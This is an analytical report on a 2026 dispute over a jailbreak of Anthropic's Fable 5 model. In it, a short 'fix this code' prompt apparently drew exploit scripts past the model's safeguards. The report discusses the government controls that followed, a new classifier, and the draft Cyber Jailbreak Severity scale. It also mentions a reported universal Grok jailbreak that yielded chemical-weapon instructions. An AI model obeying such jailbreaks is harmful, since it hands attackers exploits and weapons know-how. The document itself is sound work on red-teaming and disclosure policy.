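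The tests don't establish what else the technique might unblock. A flaw that even the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 can exploit is too easy to test whether "fix this code" would bring out the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no such abilities, but the published comparison covers only what was in Amazon's report.

A better test would use the Firefox flaws from Anthropic's system card, which Mythos 5 exploited in 88 per cent of trials and Opus 4.8 in 9 per cent. Testers could give the original Fable 5 the same flaws, using Amazon's wording, and count the working exploits. Ten trials would be enough to distinguish the two rates, because a model with a 9 per cent success rate would produce five or more exploits only about once in a thousand such tests, while one with an 88 per cent rate would almost never produce fewer than five. A high count would show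 that Anthropic had underestimated the technique, though a low count would not rule out that it worked on other tasks.

Anthropic ran the comparison itself, while its two newest models were off the market. CAISI could check the result fairly easily by trying the same code on the same models. The unpublished government tests that an official mentioned to Axios may have included this check. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison exactly, because Amazon's paper is not public.

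Moussouris provides some independent support. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also writes that Amazon's researchers gave their requests to Mythos and Opus as well as Fable 5, so the paper may already contain a comparison with a weaker model. However, she doesn't describe each model's results or claim to have repeated the tests.

### The open letter and the administration's response

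More than 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, led the effort. SC Media reports that the group published the letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", on 14 June.

According to Kahn, the signatories argued that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's latest Opus and Sonnet models, and Kimi 2.7 could all review code for flaws similarly. They added that AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits at "superhuman levels" since the previous year. They warned that the restriction took good tools away from defenders while Chinese models were improving quickly.

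The letter is good evidence of what experienced defenders thought, but it was not a second test of Amazon's finding. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the paper. Many signatories worked for companies that use such models in their own security work, so they had a practical reason to want Fable 5 back.

They also went further than Anthropic did, writing that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model, and the Firefox results support that claim. The stronger argument is that Fable 5, with its safeguards on, had not been shown to give customers those abilities.

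The government had not published its justification, and the signatories responded to what they thought it was, that Fable 5 gave attackers a unique capability gain. But in his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick cited a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Even a complete answer on capability would therefore not have addressed the department's stated legal ground.

The administration does not appear to have published a technical reply. The closest thing to one came from an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking, who, Kahn writes, told Axios that officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". The source also said it hadn't helped that Chris Krebs, whom Trump had fired as head of the federal cybersecurity agency, vouched for her analysis. These remarks may explain why her analysis had little effect on officials, but they have no bearing on whether it was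 correct.

### How the dispute ended

Anthropic and the government used several means to end the dispute, and only some of them dealt with the technical question.

| Means | What it settled | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Joint review of Amazon's report | What the technique had produced, at least by Anthropic's account | How serious that was |
| A new classifier | Whether the reported technique still worked reliably | Whether variations would work |
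| CAISI's re-test | Whether a government tester found the safeguards strong, according to Anthropic | How CAISI tested them and what it found |
| Staged access to Mythos 5 | Who could use the model in the meantime | Everything about the jailbreak |
| Political negotiation | What Anthropic would do for the government in future | How much risk is acceptable |

The classifier and the re-test came closest to resolving a technical question, though a narrow one. They showed that Anthropic could block the reported technique almost every time, but not that the technique had been dangerous.

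Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The new classifier did block the technique, but she was partly right, because it also stopped more harmless requests. Amazon's researchers had used a defensive request, so a filter that catches it is likely to block some requests from genuine defenders.

Staged access and negotiations ended the dispute without the two sides agreeing on how severe the finding was. Officials could let approved organisations use Mythos 5 whatever they thought of the jailbreak, and Anthropic could promise earlier access and quicker warnings without conceding that Amazon's finding was serious. When the controls ended on 30 June, neither side had publicly changed its view of the finding.

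The White House and Anthropic tried to agree on a way of judging future findings. *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026) describes the move towards technical standards as a sign of progress, after talks effectively collapsed on 12 June over whether to withdraw Fable 5. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and the White House move from standoff* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, the negotiators wanted common benchmarks for how far someone had bypassed the safeguards, which capabilities this exposed, and what the real-world consequences could be. They also wanted guidance on when the government should step in.

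That work was unfinished when Commerce lifted the controls. Anthropic said it had started drafting a framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, and it published an early version in July.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Testers score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the points:

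- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output that matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up an expert, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is how many different targets or attack types the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
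- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the total points give a provisional level. Testers may raise that level if they think the points understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a severe new flaw in widely used software, a jailbreak that the developer can't fix soon, and a combination with other unfixed weaknesses.

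Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", which helps explain why it adds the axes together. Adding points on a logarithmic scale multiplies the risks. Suppose each point meant a threefold increase in risk. A jailbreak with two points for gain and one for breadth would then have 3² × 3¹ = 27 times the risk of one with no points. A score of 0 for breadth would multiply the risk by 1, so a jailbreak with a single target could still be serious. Zero capability gain needs its own rule because an attacker who gains nothing poses no extra risk, whatever the other scores are.

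Adding the scores can also overstate the severity of a weak jailbreak. A public prompt that saves an attacker a few minutes on many different tasks would earn points on three axes and could outscore a secret technique that gives an expert one devastating attack. Testers could raise the secret technique's rating, but nobody could lower the public prompt's.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Anthropic's examples for the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection (typing database commands into a website's input box) is rated CJS-0 because ordinary tutorials already explain it.

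### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the zero-gain rule with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in Log4j, which a huge number of Java programs use for logging. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let an attacker take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text.

Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could. The attacker would gain a great deal, so testers would go on to score the other three axes. A technique that found only this flaw would score 0 for breadth, which would lower the total. But Log4Shell was a new critical flaw in widely deployed software, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for raising the final level.

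A model that finds Log4Shell today gives an attacker nothing new, because every scanner detects it. The capability gain is zero, so the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model has done the same thing as it would have before scanners could detect Log4Shell, and only the tools available to everyone else have changed.

### Amazon's finding on the same scale

The scores below are this report's own, not Anthropic's or the government's. Anthropic compares Fable 5 with other models already on sale. Officials have not published a baseline, so the right-hand column uses an assumed one that would support their concern, which is what an attacker could do with ordinary tools and no AI model.

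| Axis | Baseline: other AI models on sale | Baseline: tools without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker models produced the same output | Above 0, because the model saved work, but below 4, because the flaws were known or planted |
| Breadth | Not scored | Above 0, because it worked on several vulnerabilities |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Middling, because the prompt was three words long but the scripts took manual work |
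| Discoverability | Not scored | 0 while Amazon kept it confidential, and probably the full score once the prompt was public |
| Result | CJS-0 | Above CJS-0 |

Whether the finding counts therefore depends on the choice of baseline. Anthropic's draft supports the company's choice, since it counts other widely available AI models among an attacker's existing tools. If the company's comparison is correct, Amazon's finding is CJS-0 under Anthropic's rules.

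Officials worried more about what the technique might be used for next, which neither column measures. If testers had used it to get an exploit that only a model of Mythos 5's class can write, the capability gain could have been as high as 4 on either baseline. The draft lets testers raise a rating when they judge the points understate the danger, but it gives no method for estimating what an untested variation of the technique might unblock.

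Moussouris thought the restriction was pointless partly because nobody could fix the behaviour without harming defenders. But under the draft scale, the lack of a quick fix would be a reason to raise a jailbreak's rating, at least if the jailbreak gives attackers something new.

An agreed CJS score would have focused the June talks on capability gain, which testers can measure, but officials would still have had to decide how to respond. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but no government has published a rule that links a CJS level to a restriction.

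### What software vulnerability scoring suggests

Anthropic points to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as an example of an agreed standard. CVSS rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, and vendors, security teams and regulators have used it for nearly two decades. It gives them a common way to describe how bad a flaw is, even when they disagree about what to do about it.

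Log4Shell keeps its maximum CVSS base score of 10 even though scanners now detect it, because the base score describes the flaw itself. A jailbreak that finds Log4Shell drops to 0 on the CJS scale, which measures what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing options.

Jailbreaks are also harder to verify than software flaws. Anyone with the same version of a program can usually check a reported flaw, but a jailbreak may work on one attempt in five, and a developer can change the classifiers on its own servers overnight. A CJS rating would therefore need a date and a record of the set-up.

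The cybersecurity newsletter Resilient Cyber supports a common scale but warns against relying on severity scores alone. It cites research that found fixing flaws in order of CVSS severity to be no better than choosing them at random, because the score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach it. It also reports that CISA has stopped using CVSS scores to set federal repair deadlines and now uses a decision framework that considers these factors.

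Security teams can also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, EPSS can help an organisation cover the same risk with one-eighth of the repair work of a CVSS-based strategy. No comparable system exists for jailbreaks, and one would be hard to build because many researchers who find jailbreaks can't share them and developers rarely publish evidence of misuse.

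The circumstances of use matter for AI models too. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous on an agent that controls a company's servers than on a customer-service chatbot. CJS has no axis for what a model can access, though testers could consider this when deciding whether to raise a score.

### Adoption, rival scales and NIST's work

No revised version of CJS appears to have come out by early December 2026, and neither CAISI nor UK AISI is known to have adopted it. The clearest sign of possible later use is in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, where Anthropic reports that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". "Critical" is the name of the top CJS level, but the phrase may not refer to the scale. Even if it does, the statement does not rule out a jailbreak one level down.

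Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped with the draft, but that does not commit them to using it to rate jailbreaks of their own models. OpenAI uses a different test for biological misuse. Its bounty programme pays up to 50,000 dollars for a universal jailbreak that defeats a set of challenges chosen in advance (OpenAI, 2026). A jailbreak could win that prize without anyone comparing the answers it produces with what other models provide.

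Outside organisations have proposed other measures:

| Proposal | What it rates | Main difference from CJS |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS's four axes | A jailbreak's universality, depth, danger and spread | Asks whether it works on single questions, conversations or long agentic tasks |
| OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System | Many kinds of weakness in AI systems | Covers poisoned training data and misbehaving agents as well as jailbreaks |
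| MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark | A whole system | Measures how much less safe it becomes under known attacks |

UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 worked reliably enough on single questions to be a concern but was unreliable on long tasks. The depth axis in CNAS's scheme would have been useful here because it records that difference directly. The scheme's danger axis rates abilities that are already available as less severe, so the same argument about baselines could still arise.

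MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, compares how often a system answers safely in normal use and under attack. If a system answered safely 95 per cent of the time in normal use and 70 per cent under attack, the gap would be 25 percentage points. A buyer could use this gap to compare two products, but officials would learn little from it about one newly reported jailbreak.

OWASP, a non-profit that sets widely used guidelines for software security, may have the best chance of bringing the parties together. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that the founding members of OWASP's scoring project include people from NIST, the NSA, CISA, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The newsletter's author is also a founding member, so he is not neutral when he calls the project the "most natural home" for a jailbreak scale.

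NIST's work has concentrated on measuring models. On 27 July 2026 it announced a platform called AI Technology Evaluation, which Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes as providing exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. Data that developers have not seen could make comparisons between models more reliable, including those that capability gain depends on. But grading performance is a different task from rating how severe a jailbreak is, and NIST does not appear to have published a severity scale or guidance on when a finding justifies a restriction.

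### Objections to developers scoring themselves

A developer has an obvious reason to give jailbreaks of its own models low severity ratings. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), by two AI safety researchers, points out that companies like to advertise how well their models withstand red-teaming. Most companies also rate findings by criteria that outsiders can't see, so one developer may treat a jailbreak as an emergency while another barely reacts.

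Both authors have experienced this. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and finds that companies listen but dispute how severe a jailbreak is. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak of Grok to its developer and received only an automated reply. His report included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon.

The CJS rule against lowering a score gives some protection, since a company can't lower a jailbreak's rating from high to medium once it has added up the points. But during scoring, a company that wants a low rating can score the capability gain as zero, and then nobody scores the other axes. Capability gain is therefore the most important judgement for an outsider to check.

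Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS but want developers to let researchers appeal to an independent expert. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the developer would publish how often they did so. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks, rate them and warn every affected developer. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role in software security since 1988. It takes reports of flaws and helps vendors fix them before anyone publishes the details.

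CNAS would give much of this work to CAISI and the NSA, which would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations, test it on other companies' models and rate its severity. In June, that process would have given the government its own version of Anthropic's comparison and tested whether the technique worked on anything harder. A clearinghouse outside government would be better protected from political pressure but would have less access to classified information about attackers.

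Anthropic already runs a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that requires no non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with the company, and they may report the same jailbreak to other developers. But Anthropic doesn't pay them for this, and it still decides how severe each finding is.

### Objections to a moving baseline

The argument for measuring jailbreaks against current tools is that blocking what every attacker can already do protects nobody and hinders defenders. But the baseline rises as other models improve, so the same jailbreak can become less severe by this measure even if the model's developer does nothing. If Chinese models stayed about eight months behind, as CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an ability that only Fable 5 had in June 2026 could count as no capability gain by about February 2027.

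This can let every developer avoid responsibility for a shared problem. Suppose attackers can jailbreak five companies' models to write the same dangerous exploit. Each company can rate its own jailbreak CJS-0 on the grounds that the other four models can be used the same way. Attackers lose access only if all five companies fix their models, but the ratings give no company a reason to fix its own.

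It is also unclear which tools testers should count as already available to an attacker. Anthropic includes other publicly available AI models, but a model may give a dangerous answer only to someone who knows how to jailbreak it. If testers count that answer as available, one company's weak safeguard lowers the severity rating of jailbreaks in other companies' models, but if they exclude it, they may overstate how much a skilled attacker gains.

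A rating could partly address this by listing the tools used for comparison and the date. Testers could also record a second score for how much harm the output could do if no other tool provided it. Officials would then see both the extra risk from one model and the total risk from all of them. In the five-company case, each jailbreak would still have a capability gain of zero, but the second score would show that all five companies had something serious to fix.
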